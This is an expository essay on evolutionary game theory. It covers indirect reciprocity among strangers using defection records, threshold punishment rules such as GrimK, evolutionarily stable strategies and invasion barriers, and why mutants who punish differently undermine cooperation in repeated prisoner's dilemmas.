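# When cooperation survives a small group of mutants who punish differently

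## The setting: strangers, records and refusal to cooperate

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation between people who do not expect to meet again. Someone who treats a stranger well gets nothing back from that stranger. The return comes later, from other people who have learned how he behaved. Biologists use the idea to explain cooperation in large groups, and economists use it to study merchants, credit ratings and online marketplaces. In the game-theoretic version the members of a population share a rule about whom to help: they cooperate with people whose record is good and refuse people whose record is bad. Any such rule needs a line between good and bad. The problem of robustness to mutants is whether the rule remains the best one to follow after a small group arrives that draws the line somewhere else. ("Mutant" is a word from evolutionary biology, but it implies nothing genetic here.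 A mutant is just a player with a different rule.)

### The prisoner's dilemma in two numbers

Each encounter is a prisoner's dilemma in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. The standard symbols for the payoffs are T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector, where T > R > P > S.

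Four numbers are more than the analysis needs. Subtract P from every payoff, then divide by R − P. Neither step changes which of two options a player prefers, much as a switch from Fahrenheit to Celsius leaves the hotter day the hotter one. Mutual defection now pays 0, mutual cooperation pays 1, and two numbers carry everything else:

g = (T − R)/(R − P) and l = (P − S)/(R − P).

| A player's own payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
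| --- | --- | --- |
| Player cooperates | 1 | −l |
| Player defects | 1 + g | 0 |

Here g is the gain from defecting on a partner who cooperates, and l is the loss from cooperating with a partner who defects. Both are positive. *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020), the source of the central model, also assumes g < l + 1, so two cooperators together earn more (2) than a defector and a cooperator do (1 + g − l).

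With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, g = (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1 and l = (1 − 0)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. These are the values in Axelrod and Hamilton's 1981 article on the evolution of cooperation, as Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) point out in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*. In the donation game, a player can give up c to give the partner a larger benefit b. The player loses c by giving whether or not the partner also gives, so g and l both equal c/(b − c). With b = 3 and c = 1, both are 1/2. Many studies of indirect reciprocity look only at the donation game, which is an unlucky choice because the whole analysis depends on which of g and l is larger.

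### Why strangers need records

*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) starts from an example in which Alice has to trade with Bob, a stranger, and either could cheat. If they traded every week, the prospect of Alice cheating him back the week after might keep Bob honest. But she will probably never see him again, so she has nothing to threaten him with. Courts don't help much either when the contract is vague or the evidence is poor.

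*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that people in a small community can sustain cooperation even if they know only their own experience. The mechanism is contagion. If Bob cheats Alice, she starts cheating her own partners, they start cheating theirs, and the cheating eventually reaches Bob. But theorists model a very large population as a continuum, in which Bob has zero chance of meeting Alice again, or anyone affected by her defection. A player in a continuum therefore always defects unless players have some information about their partners.

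The remaining option is to let strangers see something of each other's past, so that Bob's next partners can punish him when Alice can't. Takahashi (2010) studied this arrangement, in which third parties rather than the victim punish a cheater, in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*. Online marketplaces work roughly this way. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, describes how buyers and sellers on eBay or AirBnB may live thousands of miles apart and often deal with each other only once, while legal enforcement is limited to the worst abuses. A cheater who gets a bad rating loses business with other people.

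The punishment is mild. Bob's later partners punish him only by refusing to cooperate, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that they defect.

### Records, thresholds and steady states

In the central model, a player's **record** is the number of defections the system has recorded for that player. When two players meet, each sees only the other's record, not why or against whom the other defected. A player with a record of 3 may have cheated three honest people or refused to cooperate with three cheats.

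A player may also have a mark through bad luck, because each act of cooperation has a probability ε, the **noise**, of being recorded as a defection. With ε = 0.1, a player who cooperates ten times gets one false mark on average. Real defections are always recorded correctly, though Clark and colleagues say that adding noise there too would not substantively change their results. Marks are permanent, so records only get worse with age.

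Each player lives to the next period with **survival probability** γ, and newborns with a record of 0 replace those who die, so the population size stays constant. If γ = 0.9, a life lasts ten periods on average and a tenth of the population is new each period. Without newborns, noise would eventually leave everyone with a bad record.

A **threshold rule** sets how many recorded defections make a player's record bad. Under the rule GrimK, two players cooperate if both have fewer than K recorded defections, and otherwise both defect. For example, under Grim5, a player with record 2 cooperates with a player with record 4. If he then meets a player with record 5, both defect, and his own record rises to 3 even though he followed the rule. If his record had been 4, defecting against a bad partner would have made his own record bad for the rest of his life. The name comes from "grim trigger",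 the classic strategy in which a single defection ends cooperation for good, and K is the tolerance added to it. A player who follows Grim0 always defects, because no record is below 0.

As players collect marks, die and give way to newborns, the mix of records in the population shifts. A **steady state** is a mix that reproduces itself from one period to the next. Individuals still move through it, but the shares stay put. Clark and colleagues give an example with Grim1, γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02, and it is easy to check by hand. Picture 1,000 players, of whom 248 have a clean record:

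- About a quarter of the 248, some 62 players, meet another clean player and cooperate. The other 186 meet someone with a mark, defect, and get a mark themselves.
- Noise spoils about one of the 62 records, and a fifth of the remaining players die. That leaves roughly 48.
- 200 newborns arrive with clean records, and 48 + 200 = 248.

The **good-record share**, μ, is the share of players whose record is below K. Here μ is about 0.25, so only about one in sixteen meetings is cooperative. If the rule tolerates one more mark, with the same γ and ε, it becomes Grim2, which has three steady states with good-record shares of about 0.65, 0.92 and 0.99. Which one the population settles into depends on where it started, so the rule alone doesn't determine how much cooperation there is. The idea of one steady state being "close to" another will matter later.

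A steady state describes what happens if everyone follows the rule, whether or not they would want to. In an **equilibrium**, the action the rule prescribes also maximises a player's expected payoff over the rest of his life. In a **strict equilibrium**, that action is the only best one for every pair of records that can be matched. Universal defection is the simplest example. If everyone else defects no matter what, a player who cooperates loses l today and gains nothing later, so defecting is strictly better.

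For an equilibrium that is not strict, consider the ones Takahashi built, in which players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting at every point. They are willing to reward good partners and punish bad ones, but equally willing to do the reverse. Image scoring, a well-known family of models in biology, has the same weakness. There a player helps partners with a good image and not others, but the partner's image has no bearing on the helper's own future, so he has no positive reason to discriminate. Strictness gives the rule a margin, and a margin is what a population needs if its circumstances are about to change slightly. (In ordinary games without records, a strict equilibrium is automatically evolutionarily stable, meaning that it can hold off any sufficiently rare mutant. Records complicate this, because mutants also alter the mix of records.)

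### Why g has to be smaller than l

When can a rule like GrimK be a strict equilibrium? One short argument rules out a large class of games.

Suppose Alice has a good record. If she cooperates today, she will probably avoid a mark, and avoiding it is worth v to her in later meetings, measured in the same units as today's payoff. Her record depends only on what she does, so a mark for refusing to cooperate counts the same whether her partner's record is good or bad, and v is the same for every partner.

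Now let her meet a partner with a good record, who is going to cooperate. By cooperating she gives up g, so she strictly prefers to cooperate only if v > g. Next she meets a partner with a bad record, who is going to defect. Here cooperating would cost her l, and she strictly prefers to refuse only if v < l. To treat the two partners differently, and to want to, she needs

g < v < l.

If g is not below l, no such v exists. The value of v varies with Alice's own record, because a mark hurts her more when she is one step from the threshold, but it must lie in that range at every good record.

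Economists call the case g < l **strategic complementarity**: a player gives up less by cooperating when the partner cooperates too. They call the case g > l strategic substitutability. With g = 0.4 and l = 2.8, which Clark and colleagues use in a simulation, v can fall in a wide range. With Axelrod and Hamilton's numbers, v would have to be above 1 and below 1/2, which is impossible. In the donation game with g = l = 1/2, the best option is v = 1/2, which leaves Alice indifferent.

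When g is at least l, people cannot sustain cooperation in a strict equilibrium if each player's record depends only on that player's own actions, however detailed the record is. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) proves this by considering a meeting between two players with identical records. By symmetry, they do the same thing. If they cooperate, then v > g, and hence v > l, so a player with that record also cooperates with defectors. If they defect, then v < l, and hence v < g, so a player with that record defects on everybody. Either way, nobody's behaviour depends on the partner's record. A good record therefore brings its owner no benefit, so v is zero and everyone defects.

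Whether g is smaller or larger than l in a given situation is an empirical question. Mobbing a predator is dangerous, but much less so when others join in, which suggests g < l. Price competition can also have g < l. Suppose two shops can charge 10 or 6 for an item that one customer will buy, split the sale when their prices match, and have no costs. The shops cooperate by charging 10. Then R = 5, T = 6, P = 3 and S = 0, so g = 0.5 and l = 1.5. Competition in quantities usually has g > l, because high output is most profitable when the rival keeps its output low. Gift-giving is the donation game again, with g = l.

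The condition g < l is necessary, but threshold rules need a somewhat larger gap between g and l. The argument also assumes that players cannot tamper with their records. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) lets players erase marks, and complementarity then works against cooperation, at least in equilibria that survive small private differences in what players want.

### Players who draw the line elsewhere

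Suppose a population of **incumbents** has settled into a strict equilibrium with Grim5, and **mutants** then replace a small share δ of them. The mutants look the same as incumbents and see the same records, but they follow a different **punishment rule**, which here means a different threshold. They may forgive fewer recorded defections (Grim1), forgive more (Grim9), or never cooperate with anyone (Grim0).

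Most meetings go on as before, but in some, one player now cooperates while the other defects, which never happened under a single rule. Suppose a Grim1 mutant with a clean record meets an incumbent with record 3. The incumbent considers both records good, so he cooperates. The mutant considers a record of 3 bad, so he defects and earns 1 + g, while the incumbent loses l. A Grim9 mutant can instead be the one who loses. If he has record 6 and meets an incumbent with record 2, he cooperates and the incumbent defects. The mutants also collect marks at a different rate from the incumbents, so the mix of records that everyone faces begins to change, which also changes the value of keeping one's own record good.

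There is reason to take even a tiny δ seriously. Heller and Mohlin, following a remark by Glenn Ellison, argue that any large population will contain some people who don't respond optimally to the others because of limited reasoning, odd preferences or mistaken expectations. They show that a small fraction of players with fixed behaviour is enough to destroy both the contagion equilibria and the equilibria that depend on indifference.

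In their 2020 article, Clark and colleagues asked whether GrimK remains the best rule for an incumbent population that follows it when a few mutants follow any one other threshold. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky give the formal definition in *Supplementary Information for Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*. It requires that, for small enough δ, there is a steady state in which the incumbents' good-record share is close to its old value and GrimK is still strictly optimal.

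## Evolutionarily stable strategies and how many mutants a population can resist

Biologists had a test for resistance to mutants long before game theorists built models with records. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why males of the same species who fight over mates or territory usually avoid serious injury. Using game theory and computer simulations, they argued that restraint benefits the individual animal as well as the species. The common explanation had been the benefit to the species. How well a way of fighting works depends on how the other animals fight, so they defined an **evolutionarily stable strategy**, or ESS, as one that can hold out against a rare alternative when most of the population uses it.

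In their setting, which has no records, members of a large population meet in random pairs and play a symmetric game, meaning both players have the same options and payoffs. The average payoff to a player who uses strategy x against a partner who uses y is u(x, y). Strategies can be mixed. For example, an animal may fight half the time and back down half the time.

### Two definitions and why they agree

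Suppose everyone uses x, and a share δ of the population then switches to y. Anyone's next partner is a mutant with probability δ, so the two groups earn:

- incumbents: (1 − δ)u(x, x) + δu(x, y)
- mutants: (1 − δ)u(y, x) + δu(y, y)

Under one definition, a strategy x is an ESS if, for every other strategy y, there is a positive threshold such that incumbents playing x earn strictly more than mutants playing y whenever the mutants' share of the population is below it. The largest such threshold is the **invasion barrier** against y.

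The other definition has no shares in it. It consists of two conditions that must hold for every y other than x:

- The equilibrium condition is u(x, x) ≥ u(y, x). Nobody does better against an incumbent than another incumbent does.
- The tie-break condition applies only if u(x, x) = u(y, x), and then it is u(x, y) > u(y, y). A mutant who does equally well against incumbents must do worse than they do against other mutants.

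Blanc and Hansen (2022) report in *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* that Maynard Smith and Price started from the two conditions and that Taylor and Jonker stated the version with shares in 1978.

The proof that they agree is short. Let a = u(x, x) − u(y, x), which is the incumbents' lead over the mutants when the partner is an incumbent, and let b = u(x, y) − u(y, y), their lead when the partner is a mutant. Then the incumbents' overall lead is

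(1 − δ)a + δb.

The lead changes linearly from a to b as δ goes from 0 to 1. If a is not zero, the lead has the same sign as a for small δ, whatever b is. If a is zero, the lead is δb, which has the same sign as b. So rare mutants earn less if a > 0, or if a = 0 and b > 0, which are the cases the two conditions allow.

The same line gives the size of the barrier. If the line never falls below zero, the barrier is 1, and the mutants earn less at any share. If a is positive and b is negative, the barrier is the share at which the line crosses zero, δ = a/(a − b).

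If defectors are the incumbents and cooperators are the mutants in the prisoner's dilemma without records, then a = l and b = g. Both are positive, so defection is an ESS with a barrier of 1. Unconditional cooperators never earn more than the defectors around them, however large their share of the population.

Blanc and Hansen use the Hawk-Dove game as an example where the tie-break condition decides the outcome. Two animals contest a resource. Each gets −1 if both fight and 1 if both back down. If only one fights, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In a population where everyone fights half the time, every strategy earns 1/2, so a is zero for every mutant. Against a mutant who fights with probability p, the incumbents' lead is b = 2(p − ½)², which is positive unless p = ½. So fighting half the time is an ESS, even though no animal in that population would earn less by fighting more or less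 often.

### A barrier with numbers

Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, describes the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters separately choose between stag and hare. A hare hunter always catches something. A stag hunter succeeds only if the other one hunts stag too. With a payoff of 4 for a shared stag and 3 for a hare, the game looks like this:

| A player's own payoff | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
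| --- | --- | --- |
| Player hunts stag | 4 | 0 |
| Player hunts hare | 3 | 3 |

If a share δ of a population of stag hunters switches to hare, the remaining stag hunters earn 4(1 − δ) on average and the hare hunters earn 3. The stag hunters earn more than the mutants when δ is 20% (3.2 against 3) but less when it is 30% (2.8 against 3). The two payoffs are equal at δ = 1/4, which is the barrier. The formula gives the same value with a = 4 − 3 = 1 and b = 0 − 3 = −3.

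If everyone instead hunts hare and a share δ switches to stag, the mutants earn 4δ, which is less than the hare hunters' 3 until mutants make up three quarters of the population. Both strategies are therefore ESSs, and hunting hare resists a much larger share of mutants even though it gives everyone a lower payoff. Evolutionary stability depends on how incumbents do relative to mutants, not on how well off the population is. An ESS may also resist only a small share of mutants. If the hare were worth 3.96, hunting stag would still be an ESS, but with a barrier of 1%.

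Both ESSs here are strict equilibria, and in an ordinary symmetric game every strict equilibrium is an ESS. Strictness means that a > 0 for every mutant, so the tie-break condition is never needed. Let m be the least a player can lose by using a different action against an incumbent, and let M be the most any other action can gain over the incumbents' action against some other partner. Then the barrier against any mutant is at least m/(m + M). For the stag hunters, m = 1 and M = 3, which again gives 1/4.

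### One barrier for all mutants

Under the definition of an ESS, the barrier can depend on the mutant. Suppose the mutants among the stag hunters switch to hare only with probability q. A share δ of them has the same effect on the mix of actions as a share δq of full-time hare hunters, so they earn less than the stag hunters as long as δq < 1/4. If q = 1/2, the barrier is 1/2, and if q is 1/4 or less, the barrier is 1. Full-time hare hunters are the hardest to resist, so a population that can resist 24% of them can resist 24% of any of the others.

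A barrier that works against every mutant is a **uniform invasion barrier**. *Evolutionary Stability of Polymorphic Population States in Continuous Games* (2016) uses the term "uninvadable", which Vickers and Cannings introduced in 1987, for a population that has one. Having one barrier for all mutants matters because real populations are finite. In a population of a thousand, a single mutant is already 0.1% of the total. If the barrier is 0.01% for some mutants, 0.001% for others and so on without end, no finite population is large enough to be safe from all of them, even though each barrier is positive.

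When players meet in pairs and have finitely many actions, this can't happen. Blanc and Hansen credit the result to Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund (1979). The argument generalizes the stag-hunting calculation. Every mutant strategy is either as extreme as possible or a mixture of the incumbent strategy and a more extreme mutant. Mixing in the incumbent only raises the barrier, so it is enough to check the extreme mutants. These form a closed and bounded set on which the barrier is positive and changes continuously, so it has a smallest value above zero.

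The argument fails when there are infinitely many actions. Suppose mutant k, for k = 1, 2, 3, ..., earns 1/k less than the incumbents do against an incumbent, but 1 more than they do against another mutant k. Then a = 1/k and b = −1, so the barrier is 1/(k + 1). Every barrier is positive, but the barriers approach zero as k grows, so there is no uniform one. Threshold rules also form an infinite list (Grim0, Grim1, Grim2, ...), so the theorem for finite games doesn't cover them. The argument can also fail with few actions if more than two players meet at a time, because the incumbents' lead is then a curve in δ. Blanc and Hansen cite a four-player game by Milchtaich that has an ESS without a uniform barrier.

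Even a uniform barrier protects against only one kind of mutant at a time. Suppose two groups enter the Hawk-Dove population in which everyone fights half the time: 6% who always back down and 2% who always fight. The chance that a random opponent fights drops from 50% to 48%. The mutants who fight now earn 0.56, more than the incumbents' 0.54, while the mutants who back down earn 0.52. *Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations* (2012) proves that only a pure strategy, one without randomising, can withstand several kinds of mutant at once. A strict equilibrium of a finite game can do so, because an action that is strictly the best before any mutants arrive is still the best after a small enough change in the mix of actions, however many kinds of mutant cause it.

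### Neutral mutants and stable sets

If a and b are both zero, the mutants earn the same as the incumbents whatever their share of the population. Selection neither removes nor favours these **neutral mutants**, so their share can change by chance. To allow for them, Maynard Smith weakened the tie-break condition from u(x, y) > u(y, y) to u(x, y) ≥ u(y, y). A strategy that meets the equilibrium condition and this weaker one is **neutrally stable**, which means that rare mutants may do as well as the incumbents but not better.

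Rock-paper-scissors shows how the concepts differ. Suppose a win is worth w, a loss is worth −c and a tie is worth 0, and the incumbents choose each option a third of the time. Everyone earns (w − c)/3 on average against them. An incumbent also earns (w − c)/3 against a mutant who always plays rock, while two such mutants earn 0 from each other. So if w > c, the incumbents do better than the mutants, and Sandholm confirms that their strategy is an ESS. If w = c, it is neutrally stable. If w < c, it is neither, and the game has no other equilibrium that could be.

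That last case is a reason not to rely on these definitions alone to predict what a population will do. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, argues that both definitions can be too strong, because the even mix may still be a sensible prediction of long-run average behaviour.

Bomze and Weibull showed in 1994 that, in finite two-player games, neutral stability also comes with a uniform barrier, a single share of the population below which no mutant earns more than the incumbents. Their proof has to account for the fact that the barrier against a particular mutant may drop suddenly when that mutant changes only slightly, although it can't drop to zero.

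When a population can drift between equivalent strategies, it may make more sense to ask whether the whole set of them is stable. Suppose that stag hunters can wear red or green hats, and that hats have no effect on payoffs. Hunting stag in a red hat is no longer an ESS, because mutants in green hats do equally well. But a few hare hunters still do worse than the stag hunters whatever hats people wear, so the mix of hats may drift indefinitely without letting hare hunters invade. Thomas introduced the **evolutionarily stable set** in 1985 for such cases. It is a closed set of strategies, each of which does at least as well against any nearby strategy as that strategy does against itself, and strictly better if the nearby strategy lies outside the set.

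Drift is less innocent when the strategies that are equivalent today would respond differently to tomorrow's mutants, as often happens in repeated games.

### When payoffs are not linear in the shares

Everything so far relied on random pairing, which makes each strategy's payoff an average over partners and therefore linear in the shares of the population using each strategy. In many interactions, payoffs aren't linear. A commuter's travel time, for example, depends on how many other people take the same road, and delays can grow faster than traffic. Sandholm's general model for such cases is the **population game**, in which each strategy's payoff can be any continuous function of those shares.

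The tie-break condition can then give the wrong answer. Suppose a fishing fleet works an old ground where every boat earns 1, however many boats there are. At a new ground, each boat earns 1 + δ(0.2 − δ), where δ is the share of the fleet that goes there. A few boats help each other find fish, but too many deplete the stock. The first boat at the new ground would earn 1, the same as at the old ground. If the whole fleet went, each boat would earn 0.2, and a boat that stayed behind would do better. Both of Maynard Smith and Price's conditions therefore hold, yet the boats at the new ground earn more than the others whenever they make up less than a fifth of the fleet.

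The tie-break condition uses the payoffs in a population made up entirely of mutants. The incumbents' lead in that population determines whether they are ahead or behind when mutants are rare, but only if the lead changes linearly with the mutants' share.

The remedy is to look only at populations close to the incumbent one. Let x now stand for a list of shares, one for each strategy, and write Fᵢ(y) for the payoff of strategy i when the population's shares are y. Then x is evolutionarily stable if, for every y close enough to x but different from it,

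Σ xᵢFᵢ(y) > Σ yᵢFᵢ(y).

The right-hand side is the average payoff in population y. The left-hand side is the average payoff to a tiny group that joins that population with its members divided among the strategies in the proportions x. With a tenth of the boats at the new ground, a group that kept to the old one would earn 1 and the fleet's average would be 1.001, so the old ground correctly fails the test.

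Sandholm (2015), in the *Handbook of game theory*, traces this local definition to Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund, and also cites Pohley and Thomas (1983). He states that it is equivalent to having a uniform invasion barrier. This is because the population after entry can be treated as the nearby population y. Its average payoff lies between the incumbents' and the mutants' payoffs, so the incumbents earn more than the average if and only if they earn more than the mutants. He also corrects the original two conditions by applying the tie-break only to populations near x.

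If the inequality holds for every other y, near or far, x is globally evolutionarily stable. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, prove that such an x is the game's only equilibrium, and they note that Hamilton used a version of the idea in 1967, calling it an "unbeatable strategy". For example, suppose commuters choose between two roads. One always takes 20 minutes, and the other takes 10 + 40z² minutes when a share z of commuters use it. Both take 20 minutes if the commuters split evenly. At any other split, a small group that divided itself evenly between the roads would beat the average commuter by 5(1 − 2z)²(1 + 2z) minutes, which is positive. *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (2016) cites Hofbauer and Sandholm for the general result that equilibria of such congestion games are globally evolutionarily stable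 under mild assumptions.

Sandholm acknowledges that the local definition has a weakness, because it compares the average payoffs of groups although individuals choose strategies. He values the definition mainly because it implies that the population returns to x under many of the processes by which people or animals might adjust.

A strict equilibrium is much easier to handle because it withstands any small enough change when there are finitely many strategies and payoffs are continuous in the shares. We can't simply assume the same of GrimK.

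### Records leave the payoffs after entry undefined

In a population with records, however, the shares of the strategies don't determine payoffs. If 95% of players follow Grim2 and 5% follow Grim0, a Grim2 player's payoff still depends on how many of his partners have good records, which depends on what they did in the past, which depends on the records that their own partners had. One also needs to know which steady state the population is in, because Grim2 can have three even before any mutants arrive.

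Heller and Mohlin (2015) dealt with this problem in a related model in *Stable Observable Behavior*, an early draft of *Observations on Cooperation*. Their players see a few of the partner's past actions rather than a count of defections. A pattern of behaviour is a "consistent outcome" if the observations it generates lead players to repeat it, so it serves as a steady state.

Their simplest example is a population in which everyone sees one past action of the partner and copies it. If people cooperated 70% of the time in the past, they will cooperate 70% of the time now, and the same is true of any other rate, so the rule alone doesn't determine how much people cooperate. Adding a few mutants does. Let c be the incumbents' rate of cooperation, and suppose a share δ of players, which can be as small as one in a million, always defect. The incumbents cooperate at rate c with each other and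 never with the mutants, so c = (1 − δ)c, and the only solution is c = 0. If the mutants always cooperate instead, c = (1 − δ)c + δ, and the only solution is c = 1.

Heller and Mohlin prove that whether a strategy can have more than one consistent outcome depends on how much players observe. If players see less than one past action on average, every strategy has a single consistent outcome, because with so little information, any difference in past behaviour leads to a smaller difference in later behaviour. If they see more than one on average, some strategies have several consistent outcomes.

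Whether incumbents do better than mutants after an invasion can depend on which outcome follows. Suppose that each player sees three of the partner's past actions and defects if at least two of them were defections, and that 5% of the population then switches to always defecting. With g = 0.4 and l = 2.8, one possible outcome is highly cooperative. The incumbents always defect against the mutants but defect only about 1% of the time against each other, and they earn about 0.92 per meeting while the mutants earn 0. Universal defection is also a consistent outcome, since players who see only defections keep defecting. Both groups then earn 0, so the mutants are neutral. In a third, intermediate outcome, the incumbents defect in about 44% of their meetings.

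The draft defines a strong and a weak form of evolutionary stability. A strategy is strongly stable if it has a single consistent outcome before entry, all incumbents earn the same, and there is a uniform barrier such that any group of mutants smaller than the barrier earns less than the incumbents in every consistent outcome after entry. Weak stability does not require a single outcome before entry, and the mutants need only earn less in at least one consistent outcome after entry. The two tests coincide if outcomes are always unique, and both reduce to the ordinary ESS if players observe nothing. Heller and Mohlin use the strong test to show that something is stable and the weak test to show that nothing else is, which makes each kind of result as convincing as possible.

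Neither test quite suits the question about punishment rules. The "every outcome" test can be too strict, because a cooperative population can fail it over a distant steady state that it may never reach. The "at least one" test can be too lenient, because the outcome that lets the incumbents pass doesn't have to resemble the one they were in. In the example with three observations, even if everyone was defecting before the mutants arrived, the incumbents still pass this test against them because of a cooperative outcome far from their actual situation.

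The definition that Clark and colleagues use avoids both faults because it concerns only a steady state close to the old one. Strict optimality at that steady state is at least as strong a test as a comparison of earnings, because partners see only a player's record. A mutant therefore faces the same choices as an incumbent, and he earns less whenever following a different rule changes what he does.

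## Why mutants who punish differently are hard to keep out

Punishment rules are hard to protect from mutants even without records. Suppose each player has one fixed partner, the two play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and neither forgets anything or makes mistakes. If everyone follows a rule that answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with punishment, nobody defects, so nobody has to punish. A mutant with a different punishment rule then behaves as the incumbents do and earns the same payoff, which makes him a neutral mutant.

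Mutants who would not punish defectors are hard to keep out because they cooperate like everyone else. As they spread, fewer members of the population would punish a defector, so its resistance to defectors falls. This can happen without any visible change in behaviour.

### How tit-for-tat lets defectors in

The best-known rule for fixed partners is tit-for-tat: cooperate in the first round, then do whatever the partner did in the round before. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, use payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which make g and l both 1/2. After each round there is a chance w = 3/4 of another, so a partnership lasts four rounds on average. With mutual cooperation worth 1 and mutual defection worth 0, the average totals over a partnership are:

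| A player's own total | Partner: tit-for-tat | Partner: Always Cooperate | Partner: Always Defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | 4 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Always Cooperate | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| Always Defect | 1.5 | 6 | 0 |

A defector gets 1.5 from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing afterwards, but he gets 1.5 from an unconditional cooperator in every round.

In a population of tit-for-tat players, a defector earns 1.5 while everyone else earns 4, so defection doesn't spread. A player who always cooperates also earns 4, so the share of such players can drift by chance. If that share reaches q, a lone defector earns 1.5(1 − q) + 6q, or 1.5 + 4.5q, which is more than 4 once q exceeds 5/9.

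Defectors then begin to spread, but whether they win depends on how much tit-for-tat is left. Suppose 60% of players always cooperate, 30% play tit-for-tat and 10% always defect. The defectors earn 4.05, the tit-for-tat players 3.55 and the unconditional cooperators 3.40. The average is 3.51, so tit-for-tat is still above average because the unconditional cooperators earn less. If each rule grows or shrinks according to how its payoff compares with the average, tit-for-tat spreads whenever defectors are present and its own share is above one sixth. As the defectors displace the unconditional cooperators, they increasingly meet tit-for-tat players, who outcompete them. The defectors take over only if drift has already reduced tit-for-tat to below one sixth.

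Defectors can protect tit-for-tat if a few are always present. A tit-for-tat player loses 0.5 to a defector and an unconditional cooperator loses 2, so selection then works against Always Cooperate, which would otherwise be neutral.

Drift can undo defection as well. In a population of defectors, García and van Veelen's neutral mutant is suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner. Among defectors it always defects, so it can spread by drift. A second mutant, which cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner, earns 2.5 against a suspicious player and loses 0.875 against a defector. It does better than the rest of the population once more than 7/27 of the players, about 26%, are suspicious.

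### Two mutants at once

Drift may take a very long time in a large population, but Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, found a problem that doesn't depend on drift. They were answering Axelrod, who had argued that strategies such as tit-for-tat are evolutionarily stable and that reciprocal cooperation is therefore likely to evolve among individuals who meet repeatedly.

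Their example has two mutants in a population of tit-for-tat players. One plays tit-for-two-tats, which punishes only after two defections in a row. The other plays suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. When a tit-for-tat player meets the suspicious player, each copies the other's previous move, so they take turns defecting for as long as the partnership lasts. With the payoffs above, the tit-for-tat player gets 1.43. A tit-for-two-tats player doesn't punish the first defection. The suspicious player copies that cooperation in the second round, both cooperate from then on, and the tit-for-two-tats player gets 2.5.

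Tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats earn the same against everyone except suspicious players. So the forgiving mutants earn more than the incumbents if even one player in a million is suspicious. The suspicious players do badly at first, because they earn only 2.57 from tit-for-tat, but new mutations can keep adding a few of them. They also earn 4.5 from tit-for-two-tats, so if the forgiving mutants make up more than about 74% of the population, being suspicious becomes an advantage.

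The construction works against any pure strategy if partnerships last long enough. A "provocateur" does the opposite of whatever the incumbents do in the first round. Incumbents never see this from each other, and because their strategy is pure, they have one fixed response to it. A "twin" copies the incumbents in everything except that response. The provocateur then cooperates for ever with anyone who responds like the twin and defects for ever on anyone who responds like an incumbent. The twin therefore earns more than an incumbent from provocateurs and as much from everybody else.

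Variety among the incumbents doesn't keep these mutants out either. Farrell and Ware (1989), in *Evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, extended the result to finite mixtures of pure strategies. In such a mixture, many situations never come up between incumbents. A mutant can copy one of the incumbents' strategies everywhere except in one of those situations, and it will earn exactly what the players it copies earn.

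These results rule out an ESS in this game, but they don't mean that cooperation must collapse. How tit-for-tat fares depends on which mutants keep arriving. Defectors give it an advantage over Always Cooperate, while suspicious players give tit-for-two-tats an advantage over it.

### Asking for less

Bendor and Swistak (1995), in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation*, set out to explain why Axelrod and his critics could both be right. They required only neutral stability. Tit-for-tat can meet that requirement, but so can an enormous number of other strategies, including very uncooperative ones, so we can predict little about what a population will do from knowing that a strategy is neutrally stable.

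Bendor and Swistak therefore compared strategies by the size of the invasion each can resist, and found that conditionally cooperative strategies such as tit-for-tat resist the largest invasions. In the example above, tit-for-tat players do better than defectors until the defectors reach five sixths of the population. Defectors can resist tit-for-tat players only until those players reach one sixth.

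This is a good argument for cooperation if the incumbents still use tit-for-tat when the defectors arrive. But neutral drift may have replaced some of them by then, and the resulting population has a lower barrier against defectors.

A calculation based on Stewart and Plotkin (2014), *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, shows how easily this can happen. They call a strategy evolutionary robust if selection doesn't favour any new mutant in a population that uses it, and they worked out which strategies are robust when players react only to the previous round of an endless game. In a donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, g and l are again 1/2. Let p be a player's chance of cooperating after a round in which he cooperated and his partner cheated him. A strategy that keeps up mutual cooperation is robust if its chance of cooperating is below 2(1 − p) after mutual defection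 and below 3(1 − p) after a round in which the player cheated a cooperating partner. For tit-for-tat, p is 0, so the limits are 2 and 3. Its two chances are 0 and 1, so it is robust. For Always Cooperate, p is 1, so both limits are 0. Its two chances are both 1, so it isn't robust. Yet nothing prevents Always Cooperate from drifting into a population that uses tit-for-tat.

Van Veelen (2012), in *Robustness against indirect invasions*, proposed a test that takes this into account. In an indirect invasion, a neutral mutant spreads by drift and gives another mutant an advantage it didn't have before. A neutrally stable strategy is robust against indirect invasions if no chain of neutral mutants, however long, gives another mutant such an advantage. An earlier version of the paper, *But Some Neutrally Stable Strategies are More Neutrally Stable than Others* (van Veelen, 2010), proved that a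 strategy that passes this test forms a stable set together with the neutral mutants that can follow from it, as in the earlier example of hunting stag with hats of either colour.

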